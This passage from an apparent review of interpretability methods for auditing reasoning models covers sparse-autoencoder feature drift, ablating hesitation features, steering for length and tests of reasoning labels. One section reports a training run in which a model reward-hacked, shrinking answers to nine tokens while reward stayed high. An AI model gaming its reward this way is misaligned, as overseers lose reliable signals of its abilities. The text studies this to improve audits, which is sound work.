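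The controls have the same number of features as R but, as far as the description shows, are not matched for activity. The criteria favour features that are strong in mathematical responses, so ablating R probably removes much more from the activations than ablating a random set. A stricter control would remove equally active features, or an equally large random part of each activation. The reported effects also vary without explanation. Elsewhere the drop on GSM8K is 0.300, or between 0.34 and 0.37 depending on the algorithm. A model that starts at 0.358 can't lose 0.37, so these tests must have used other models or settings. The ablations at 3B and 7B were inconclusive.

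Holding R's features at a chosen strength in the base model raised accuracy by at most 0.06, while reinforcement learning added about 0.34 in that comparison. R stayed active throughout the trained model's responses but faded during the base model's. Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on a process the model has to sustain, which holding features at a fixed strength can't supply. It's also possible that R is active because the model is still calculating, and fades when the base model loses track of the calculation. R would then be a useful sign of ongoing calculation, but strengthening it wouldn't make the model calculate.

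### A run whose answers shrank to nine tokens

In one long run on an enlarged set of mathematics problems, responses to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The model had learned to write only an answer inside its formatting wrapper. On unseen GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, the same checkpoints still produced solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features behaved as before. Du and colleagues call this reward hacking confined to the training distribution.

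They don't explain how the model could answer correctly in nine tokens. It might have memorised the answers, since the run was long and the reward depended only on the answer. It might also have learned to solve familiar types of problem without writing the steps. Changing the numbers in the training problems would help distinguish these explanations, because memorised answers would then be wrong.

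An audit needs both held-out benchmarks and training prompts. With only the benchmarks, an auditor would have found nothing unusual about this model, and with only the training prompts, they might have concluded that it could no longer reason. The audit should preferably also include altered versions of the training problems, to locate where the behavior changes. The auditor should report feature drift separately for each group of prompts, since an average over all of them could hide a large change in one group.

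A shortcut can also make responses shorter, as in this case, and an audit that looks only for features that lengthen responses will miss this kind of failure. Reading features at the last prompt token could in principle catch it, because the model may already be in a different state when it is about to give a bare answer. That would require measuring drift on the training prompts, and Du and colleagues report no such measurement for this run.

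### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably, which is known as elicitation. Du and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that training makes the model favour solutions the base model could already produce. They also cite opposing work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who argue that training encourages correct reasoning, and by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), who report that prolonged training can extend what a model is able to solve.

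The most direct evidence for elicitation comes from repeated sampling. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. They then sampled 64 responses to each problem from the untrained model. On average, a single sample had a 23.5% chance of being right. With 8 samples, the chance of at least one right answer was 78%, and with all 64, every problem had at least one right answer.

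The result is clear but narrow. None of the 29 problems went unsolved, but the true share of unsolvable problems could still be as high as about 10%. GSM8K is also a grade-school benchmark, so few of its problems are likely to be beyond the base model's ability. The measure also counts any right answers that the model reached through faulty reasoning.

Further evidence comes from another comparison by Du and colleagues, in which a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's GSM8K score almost as much as training did. The base model scored 39.6% without examples and 74.8% with them, while the trained model scored 76.0% without examples. The researchers don't name the model in this comparison, so its scores can't be compared directly with those in the steering table.

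On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. But when the trained model received the examples, its score fell to 45.0%, so the examples may have held both models back. Better prompts might have got more from the base model, so the gain from training may not be something that prompting couldn't draw out.

The stronger case for new abilities rests on long training runs. GRPO can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, so at first it has to build on solutions the model already finds occasionally. As the model improves at those problems, it may start to solve ones it previously couldn't, and then learn from them too. A run of 600 steps leaves little time for this. The continued run by Du and colleagues offers some support for this explanation, but it doesn't establish a new ability, because they didn't check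 whether the base model could solve the newly solved problems with enough samples. The report by Mingjie Liu and colleagues is more directly relevant because it concerns the limit of what a model can solve.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves the problem in 2.8% of attempts, but has an 84% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 60% of attempts. By the sampling test, training only elicited an ability the model already had, even though the model has become far better at reasoning for a user who asks once. Evidence that training elicited an existing ability is therefore not evidence that it taught the model a shortcut.

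A frozen base SAE can't show whether training created new features, because it represents every checkpoint using features learned from the base model. In a pooled SAE, a new concept could appear as a feature that is inactive at step 0 and active later. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it. A model could also gain an ability by combining existing features in a new order, in which case no new feature would appear in any dictionary.

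## Changing features to test their effect on reasoning and length

Drift measurements show which features strengthened while a model's score rose, but a feature can strengthen without contributing to the score. To test whether it contributed, researchers steer or ablate the feature. To test whether it produces filler, they need to measure response length and accuracy together. If ablating a feature halves response length without changing accuracy, the lost text was padding on those problems. If amplifying a feature makes responses longer and more accurate, the feature may have improved the reasoning, or the extra tokens alone may have helped.

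A matched-length control can separate these last two explanations. The auditor makes the unsteered model write as much as the steered one, for example by preventing it from ending its reasoning, and then compares their accuracy. The main comparisons in the studies below lack this control, so their token counts must serve as a rough substitute.

### A sparse model of what fine-tuning changed

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that describes how post-training changed the MLPs. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's output. Their results therefore concern supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement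 learning.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. A transcoder adapter predicts only the change that post-training made to that output:

T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_post(x)

Here x is the input to the MLP. Hu and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's and added an adapter with 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers. They trained only the adapters to match the reasoning model's activations and next-token predictions, with an L1 penalty to keep few features active. They also passed activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and added a loss term that compares the predictions. This pushes each adapter to produce activations that the original later layers can use.

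An adapter needs very few features because it doesn't have to describe what the base MLP already does. In the version the researchers analysed, an average of 1.4 features fire per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical full reconstructions. Every feature represents a change in MLP computation, so auditors don't have to sort new features from shared ones, as they would with a crosscoder. However, a feature may detect a concept that the base model already had and only respond to it in a new way.

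Without adapters, the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs gave short responses, and its most likely token differed from the unmodified reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions. So the changes to attention were not enough to produce long reasoning. Adapters reduced the share of differing tokens to 9.2–13.6%, close to the 8.5% from fine-tuning the MLPs directly. The models with adapters matched the reasoning model's response lengths and typically recovered 50–90% of its accuracy gain.

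Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 adapter features based on the text they fired on and the tokens they promoted. It labelled about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as reasoning behaviour, such as expressing doubt or returning to an assumption. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning training mostly added domain knowledge, though they call the count a rough proxy. The count doesn't measure the features' effects, and one feature that makes the model start again could matter more than a hundred that fire on commas. The example texts also all came from mathematics, code and science, where technical features would be common anyway.

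### Removing hesitation

To find out what makes the model write "Wait", Hu and colleagues built attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In their main example, the model had just correctly answered 70 to a competition problem, and "Wait" was the most likely next token. Features that directly promote hesitation words contributed the most. These features depended on "template features", which fire only on formatting tokens in the prompt. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and no adapter feature for checking the answer appeared in the graph.

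So the hesitation looks more like a habit than a response to a suspected mistake. Graphs for several other cases looked similar. But habit can't fully explain the hesitation in every model, because Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 models wrote "wait" much more often after a planted error.

The researchers then selected every feature of these two types. They found 4,812 features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most, and 811 template features, which together make up 2.4% of all adapter features. Removing the first group lowered the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and removing both groups lowered it to 0.5. The average response shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500.

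They also did the reverse, adding the features to the model with base MLPs, which almost never hesitated. Template features alone raised the rate of "wait" to 0.2 and hesitation features alone raised it to 1.5, but adding both groups raised it to 8.2. As a control, the researchers removed or added random features. Even 50,000 random features had smaller effects on hesitation and length than the 5,623 selected ones.

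Removing both groups left accuracy unchanged on MATH-500, the AMC 2023 mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Responses became less than half as long, falling from 7,200 tokens to 3,200 on AMC, for example. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, a loss of about 18 correct answers across ten attempts at each of 30 problems. The set is small, but it contains the hardest mathematics problems in the comparison, where rechecking is most likely to help. Wu and colleagues saw a similar loss on AIME 2024 when they trained a model with a tighter length cap.

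Most of the hesitation on the other three benchmarks therefore seems to have been padding for this model. The size of the effect is less certain because these results come from the model with adapters. To test the original reasoning model, the researchers added a negative copy of the selected features. This made the text incoherent at full strength, but at half strength it shortened responses with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

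The second is that the evaluation cut responses off when they became repetitive. This happened to an average of 8.3% of the full adapter model's responses (17.7% on AIME), but only 0.2% of the original model's. Hu and colleagues don't report this rate for the model after ablation. If ablation caused more repetition, early cut-offs would explain part of the shortening. The unchanged accuracy on three benchmarks suggests this was not the main cause.

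Banning words lowered accuracy far more. Galichin and colleagues prevented DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model from writing any of their ten reasoning words. Its responses on AIME 2024 shrank only from 12,400 tokens to 9,100, but accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6%. Banning the same number of random words lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on AIME 2024 and 3.8 points on MATH-500, and made responses slightly longer.

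Shorter output is unlikely to explain this damage, since Hu and colleagues removed a larger share of the text with much less harm, although in a different model. The choice of banned words may explain it better, because the list includes "therefore", "another" and "let me", which often introduce a real step in the reasoning. A ban also takes effect only when the model chooses its next word, so a model that is about to reconsider has to continue with a different word. Removing features can act earlier, by making the model less likely to reconsider.

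*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* reduced hesitation by a third method. Its SAE learned from one activation per reasoning step in a small distilled model, and its directions formed the separate clusters for short and long responses described earlier. The clusters alone don't show which directions control length. To test a direction for its effects, the researchers changed the part of the activation h that lies along it:

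h′ = h − α w (wᵀh)

The vector w has length 1, so α = 1 removes that part completely and a negative α amplifies it. With an average of the directions specific to reflection, the strongest suppression reduced the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 58.6, and the strongest amplification raised it to 166.9. But these counts also depend on length. If a model writes half as many steps of every kind, it writes half as many reflection steps, even though the share of its steps that are reflection hasn't changed. That share would be a better measure.

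The researchers also searched for directions that made the model more certain of its next token. Steering along these directions reduced reflection steps by 63% and backtracking steps, in which the model abandons an approach, by 83%. The drops were unequal, so the model wasn't writing uniformly less. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30.

They also combined three such directions, learning a separate mixture for each problem at test time. Accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points with 13.69% fewer tokens. Longer outputs can't explain the gain, since the outputs were shorter, but fitting the mixture to each problem might. An auditor could check this by learning a mixture of three random directions in the same way.

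### Steering towards longer reasoning

Amplifying a feature leaves more room for length to explain a gain. Galichin and colleagues selected their features with a formula they call ReasonScore, which for feature i is

ReasonScore_i = H_i^0.7 × (μ_i,near / Σ_j μ_j,near) − (μ_i,far / Σ_j μ_j,far)

Here μ_i,near is the feature's mean strength from two tokens before to three tokens after each of the ten reasoning words, and μ_i,far is its mean strength elsewhere. Each mean is divided by its total over all features. H_i runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words. A high score shows that a feature is active near these words, but only separate tests can show whether it responds to reasoning.

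Galichin and colleagues report in their abstract that amplifying such features raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 points and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%, but these two results come from different features, as the table shows.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 12,400 | 93.2 | 3,900 |
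| 4395 | 56.7 | 14,700 | 95.4 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14,100 | 94.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12,000 | 95.0 | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11,100 | 93.0 | 3,400 |

Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain (11 of 500 problems) with only 5% more text. Feature 16778 lengthened responses by 20.5% but raised accuracy by 0.8 points (four problems). Feature 61104 raised accuracy on both benchmarks while shortening responses, so extra length can't explain its gains. Length could still explain the gains from the first two features. The researchers didn't compare them with an unsteered model writing equally long responses, or with random features amplified to the same degree.

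The gains are also uncertain. Galichin and colleagues first tested all 46 of their hand-checked features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 lowered it by at most two points, and the other eight lowered it by more, up to four points. They then reported results for the best features on the same benchmark, and selecting and evaluating features on the same problems tends to overstate the benefit. They didn't use AIME to select features, but the largest gain there, 13.4 points, amounts to four problems out of 30.

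It is also unclear whether the baseline used the same scoring as the steered runs. The steering results use a majority vote over four responses, but the unsteered scores are identical to those the researchers elsewhere label as single-attempt accuracy. If the baseline used single attempts, voting would account for some of the improvement.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* gives clearer evidence that steering can add length without adding accuracy. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the same distilled Llama model and its base. At the token just before "wait", they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they set each feature to zero:

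m_j = P(wait) − P(wait, with feature j set to zero)

A feature with a positive m_j promotes the word "wait", and one with a negative m_j suppresses it. Computing m_j exactly for 32,768 features would take too many runs, so the researchers approximated it from the gradient. They kept the 50 features with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. The features that promoted "wait" mostly fired during backtracking and checking, while those that suppressed it were more varied. Some of the latter fired when the model started again or finished its reasoning.

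The researchers then amplified four features, one at a time, on 100 MATH-500 problems. The model had solved 81 of these without steering. They steered only the first 100 tokens of each response, because steering the whole response made the text worse.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81% | +39% |
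| 25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61% | +45% |

All four features lengthened the responses, including the three the researchers had selected for making "wait" less likely. With those three, the model wrote 21–39% more text, but the number of problems it solved stayed within three of the baseline. With the fourth, it solved 20 fewer problems.

One possible reason is that steering disturbed the opening of the response and the model needed extra text to recover. In the published examples, the steered model repeated that it didn't know something, or brought up unrelated news. Steering with random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but the paper's main experiments don't include that test, so a longer response after steering is weak evidence that a feature promotes reasoning.

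### Steering a base model

If post-training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, then steering its base model at the right moments should reproduce much of the gain. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

They first trained an SAE with only 5–15 features on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. They treated these features as categories of reasoning, such as applying a known formula. For each category, they learned a vector that pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model would write next. To solve a problem, both models predict each next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the base model writes that token. If they differ, the SAE selects a category from the reasoning model's activation, and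 the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 39.1%, its version trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.6%, and the hybrid scored 55.2%, recovering about 83% of the gain. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% for the four that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. The hybrids for the reinforcement learning models steered only about 5–12% of tokens.

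Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning adds new ones. Their best evidence is the comparison at 32B, because both reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached about 97% on GSM8K. The hybrid recovered 94% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 32% for the fine-tuned one. The contrast also fits Shi and colleagues' crosscoder results, in which supervised fine-tuning changed a model's activations more than reinforcement learning did.

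This experiment has better controls than the other steering experiments. On two pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the 32B model and nothing for the 1.5B model. A general disturbance therefore can't explain the gains.

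Response length could still explain the gain in accuracy. A learned vector might help mainly by keeping the base model working when it would otherwise have stopped, which the random vectors wouldn't do. The main results compare accuracy under a 2,048-token limit but don't compare how much each model wrote. A matched-length control would make the base model continue without the vectors until its response was as long as the hybrid's.

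Better prompting might also close part of the gap. Without steering, the 32B base model solved only about 70% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Du and colleagues found that a few worked examples raised a base model's score on that benchmark almost as much as training did.

The token limit may not have applied to the fine-tuned models in the same way as to the hybrids. Venhoff and colleagues report that DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B scored 94.0% on MATH-500 within 2,048 tokens, but Galichin and colleagues measured an average of 3,900 tokens for what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark, with a similar score. The model may have written much less in the first study. But if the limit applied differently, the hybrids had fewer tokens to reason with than the model they were meant to match, and part of their low recovery would come from the limit on length.

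### Hedging features and failed attempts

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that filler is linked to wrong answers, though it doesn't test this by changing features. It uses an SAE during reinforcement learning to give each token its own credit. It compares the token's features with those in other attempts at the same problem. The token's score is its average similarity to correct attempts minus its average similarity to incorrect ones. On algebra and geometry problems, the features with the lowest average scores included ones labelled as hedging clauses, pronoun filler and discourse markers such as "so" and "but". Features for calculation and geometric terms scored highest.

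This is a correlation, and length may contribute to it. Each comparison gives the most weight to the tokens in the other attempt that match best, and a longer attempt has more chances of containing a close match. If failed attempts tend to be longer, common filler words could score low for that reason alone. Failed attempts may also contain more hedging because the problem was hard for the model, in which case removing the hedging wouldn't make them succeed.

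Zhao and colleagues tested the score by editing single steps. Introducing an error lowered the score of the edited tokens on average, and correcting one raised it. These edits changed whether a step was correct, so they don't show that hedging causes failure.

### A worked length audit

Suppose reinforcement learning lengthens a model's average response from 400 tokens to 700. The auditor finds hesitation features that strengthened during training and ablates them in the trained model. The average response drops to 520 tokens, and the model still solves 120 of 200 test problems. On a first calculation, these features account for

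(700 − 520) / (700 − 400) = 180 / 300 = 60%

of the growth. That figure assumes that the features had no effect on length before training. If ablating them in the base model shortens its responses from 400 tokens to 340, the growth without these features is 520 − 340 = 180 tokens instead of 300. Their share of the growth is then 120 / 300, or 40%.

Ablating random features may also shorten responses, so the auditor should ablate several random sets that are about as active as the hesitation features. If this shortens the trained model's responses to 660 tokens on average, 40 of the 180 tokens cut by ablating the hesitation features could come from simply disturbing the model. The remaining 140 would be specific to those features.

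The ablation may also have damaged the model, which can shorten responses if the model stops early or the evaluation cuts off repetitive text. The auditor can check how many responses finish normally and whether the model still performs well on tasks that need little reasoning. The unchanged total of 120 right answers is reassuring, but with 200 problems the 95% confidence interval around 60% extends about seven points either way. The total can also stay the same when gains on some problems offset losses on others, as in this breakdown.

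| Problems | Number | Right before ablation | Right after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 150 | 110 | 114 | 600 | 400 |
| Harder | 50 | 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 880 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 120 | 700 | 520 |

On the easier problems, the model wrote a third less and did slightly better, so the missing text was probably padding. On the harder problems, it lost four of its ten right answers. Four answers are too few to confirm a real loss, so the auditor would need more hard problems and several attempts at each. If the loss is confirmed, the same features produce padding on easy problems and useful text on hard ones, much as the AIME result of Hu and colleagues suggests. Some models can also use contentless tokens as working space, so the auditor should check whether the lost answers return when neutral tokens replace the missing text.

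## Tests of whether reasoning features respond to reasoning

A feature labelled "rechecking" might strengthen during training even if the model doesn't recheck its work more. In the passages used to label the feature, rechecking appears together with words that announce it, such as "let me verify", and the feature could respond to either. To tell which, researchers need some text with only the words and some with only the rechecking.

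Most reasoning labels have done badly in tests of whether the features respond to reasoning. However, a feature that only detects words can still affect what a model does, and a word detector is the right tool for some questions about filler.

### Choosing candidates by contrast

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, began with a common way of finding reasoning features, which is to compare reasoning text with other text. They took chains of thought from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary web text from a third. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, ran a model over them and recorded each feature's maximum activation on each piece. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d:

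d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The researchers kept the top 100 features for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection). The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, so the features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

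A chain of thought about mathematics, though, differs from a web page in topic, notation and grammatical person as well as in reasoning, and 64 tokens leave little room for an argument. In the Gemma models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features, which suggests that many features track something specific to one collection. ReasonScore, which Galichin and colleagues used to pick features active near ten reasoning words, depends even more on vocabulary.

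### Injecting a few words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 pieces of web text and compared the feature's activation there with its activation on 500 unmodified pieces. They tried eight insertion methods, such as placing three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

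| Effect of the best injection | Range across the 14 configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 23–66% | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | 10–55% | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in these configurations therefore responded at least a little to the injected words. The range widens to 43–96% with eight more configurations that cover other models and ways of ranking features. An earlier version of the paper reported 59–94% across 20 configurations.

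These totals include small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that an injected text activates the feature more than an unmodified one in about 56% of random pairs, compared with 71% for a d of 0.8. A small effect shows that the feature is sensitive to certain words but doesn't show that those words explain the feature. In two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the candidates showed a large effect.

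Mean activations can match even when typical activations differ. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, mean activation was 417 on unmodified text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so typical activation after injection was less than half that on reasoning text.

The comparison with unmodified text also doesn't show whether unrelated words would have had some of the same effect. In the same configuration, placing the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features. Language models often process the first position unusually, so part of the effect may come from the position. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of it does.

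Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the test on 100 features of DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B. They again found some features that a few words could trigger and others that the words hardly affected. They also developed a measure that needs no inserted text. It calculates how much a small change to the token at each position t would change the feature's activation, and calls the squared size of that influence J_t. The feature's nonlocality is then

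p_t = J_t / Σ J

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

H is 0 bits if a single position has all the influence and 3 bits if eight positions matter equally. At the layer where Lin and colleagues repeated the injection test, features with a large injection effect averaged 4.38 bits and features with a negligible one averaged 4.68. The two measures therefore tend to agree on which features depend more on context. But those averages correspond to about 21 and 26 equally important positions, so even the features that a few words can trigger depend on many positions in the surrounding text.

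### Searching for counterexamples

Some features hardly responded to injection, so single words and short phrases couldn't explain them. Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test up to 20 of these features per configuration. Given passages where a feature fired, the model proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most strongly, keeping their meaning but avoiding the pattern.

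Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the reasoning passage with the highest activation. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature less than a twentieth as strongly as that passage. The search stopped once it had found three of each, or after ten rounds.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, and it rejected 236 with high confidence. It also rejected all 126 features from the other eight configurations. In the published examples, one Gemma feature fired on passages that split an arithmetic problem into parts, but also on advice to wrap plates separately when packing china. Another fired on a first-person calculation of how many stickers Jane had left, but not on a paraphrase that described the same subtraction impersonally.

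This is good evidence that the features are sensitive to style, but the test is very strict. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind for a feature. A feature that responded correctly to 90% of them would still produce about five errors of each kind in a full search, and the search stops after three of each. The result shows that every label had exceptions, but not how often the label is wrong. The researchers also don't report running the same test on a detector known to work, so it's unclear whether any feature could have passed.

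Some of the test texts are also debatable. One describes packing china in a sensible order, which involves planning, and Ma and colleagues count planning as a form of reasoning. Another is an impersonal summary of a subtraction, which may leave out the working as well as the first-person style.

In a more balanced comparison, Lin and colleagues measured how much of each feature's activation remained after a paraphrase and how much remained after shuffling the original words, then subtracted the second from the first. The result should be positive if a feature responds to meaning and negative if it responds to words. The scores rose only weakly with nonlocality, with a rank correlation of 0.27 across 96 features. The score also measures how much a feature depends on wording, which a search for exceptions does not.

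### Why sparse coding might favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect cue detectors. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs throughout reasoning text, such as "let me". The vector g stands for the content, which varies from problem to problem and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. The numbers a and b set the size of each part. In this model, the dictionary has a feature for each of these directions, which is a generous assumption.

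An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks each feature's strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero, much as it erases weak base directions in crosscoders. Suppose that a and b are both 1, so the cue and the content start out equally large, that the content spreads over 100 directions, and that λ is 0.4. The cue drops from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy (squared strength). The content has a typical strength of only 0.1 in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.2, and the few directions above the cutoff keep about 1% of its energy.

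TopK is milder. In this example, with five active features, it would keep the whole cue and about a quarter of the content's energy. It would keep less of the content if the content were spread over more directions with the same number of active features.

The argument depends on the content being spread out. Real SAEs learn their dictionaries, and if most steps of reasoning use a few recurring operations, such as subtracting or comparing two cases, an SAE could learn a feature for each and preserve them with little sparsity penalty. The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues found may be of this kind. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of how SAEs learn, and that reasoning might be spread across many features in a way that tests of single features would miss.

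*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) provides some support for that last possibility. It compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma 3 27B and found that the sets of active features overlapped, though the sentences shared no words or script. That result concerns whole sets, so it doesn't show that the label on any one feature is correct.

Another response is to change the SAE. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, so that a single word has less influence. They chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, and fixed its detection threshold before testing it on new passages. When they removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, their best SAE for this task still detected backtracking in 66% of passages. Two SAEs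 that encode each token separately detected it in less than 5%. The chunk SAE also mostly did not respond to passages that had the cue words but no reasoning.

So the failures that Ma and colleagues found don't extend to every kind of SAE. But Wang and colleagues studied a base model reading finished passages, not a reasoning model writing its own chain of thought. A chunk average also can't show at which token the model's reasoning changed, which an auditor needs to know to decide what to delete in a test for padding.

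### Finished answers and good reasoning

Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning avoids having to compare mathematics with web pages. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this by collecting 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from GRPO training and training an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them.

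The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. It is near 1 when they form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that separated the groups individually and mapped the responses with UMAP, which places similar items close together. Because they chose the features and measured the separation on the same responses, the selection explains part of the rise.

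The two groups also differed in format and length. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward responses and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the reasoning block was closed in 100% and 83% respectively. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward responses and 453 for low-reward ones. To test how well the text alone could separate the groups, the researchers trained a classifier using only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high-reward response above a random low-reward one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out responses. A classifier using only length, whether the reasoning block was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached 0.70.

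Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a response is complete. The evidence that words alone can separate the groups is stronger than the evidence that completeness explains the separation. The 0.70 varied by about 0.20 in cross-validation, and the word classifier still scored 0.83 after digits and answer-formatting cues were removed. Some other difference in vocabulary, perhaps from the types of problem in each group, must also help it. The researchers don't report an AUC for their SAE's features on held-out responses, so it is unclear whether those features add information beyond the words.

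The researchers also ran an SAE that others had trained on ordinary text. It didn't separate the groups, with a silhouette score of 0.012. The 50 features that differed most between the groups reached only 0.02 after mapping. The researchers take this to mean that their own SAE had fitted its training sample. They leave to future work a further control, in which an SAE would be trained in the same way on responses not selected by reward. If that SAE separated the groups as well, the reward would have contributed nothing.

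When an audit uses reward to find features, unfinished responses can distort the results. A response cut off by the token limit gets no reward, however sound its reasoning, so a feature for "about to state the answer" will correlate with reward. The auditor can reduce this distortion by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem, using only complete responses of similar length.

A weak baseline can hide the same confound. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports that features of whole reasoning steps predict a step's correctness at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common class. A word-count classifier would be a harder and more informative baseline.

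### What a language model can find by reading

Before training an SAE, an auditor could ask a language model how two models' responses differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an SAE method on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of responses, and a clustering step groups them into hypotheses such as "model B gives shorter answers". The SAE method passes both models' responses through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and identifies features that fire in more of one model's responses than the other's. Neither method examines the internals of the models being compared, so the study tests SAEs as tools for analysing text.

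The researchers wanted hypotheses that hold on new prompts, would interest a practitioner, and are neither too narrow nor too vague. To check the first, a judge model read response pairs for 500 unseen prompts. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behavior appears. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the predicted model shows it more strongly. Earlier work had used a single score, which amounts to

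frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behavior scores 0.1 if it appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model, or if it appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. An auditor would treat these two findings very differently, which is a good reason to report both how often a behavior appears and how often it points to the right model.

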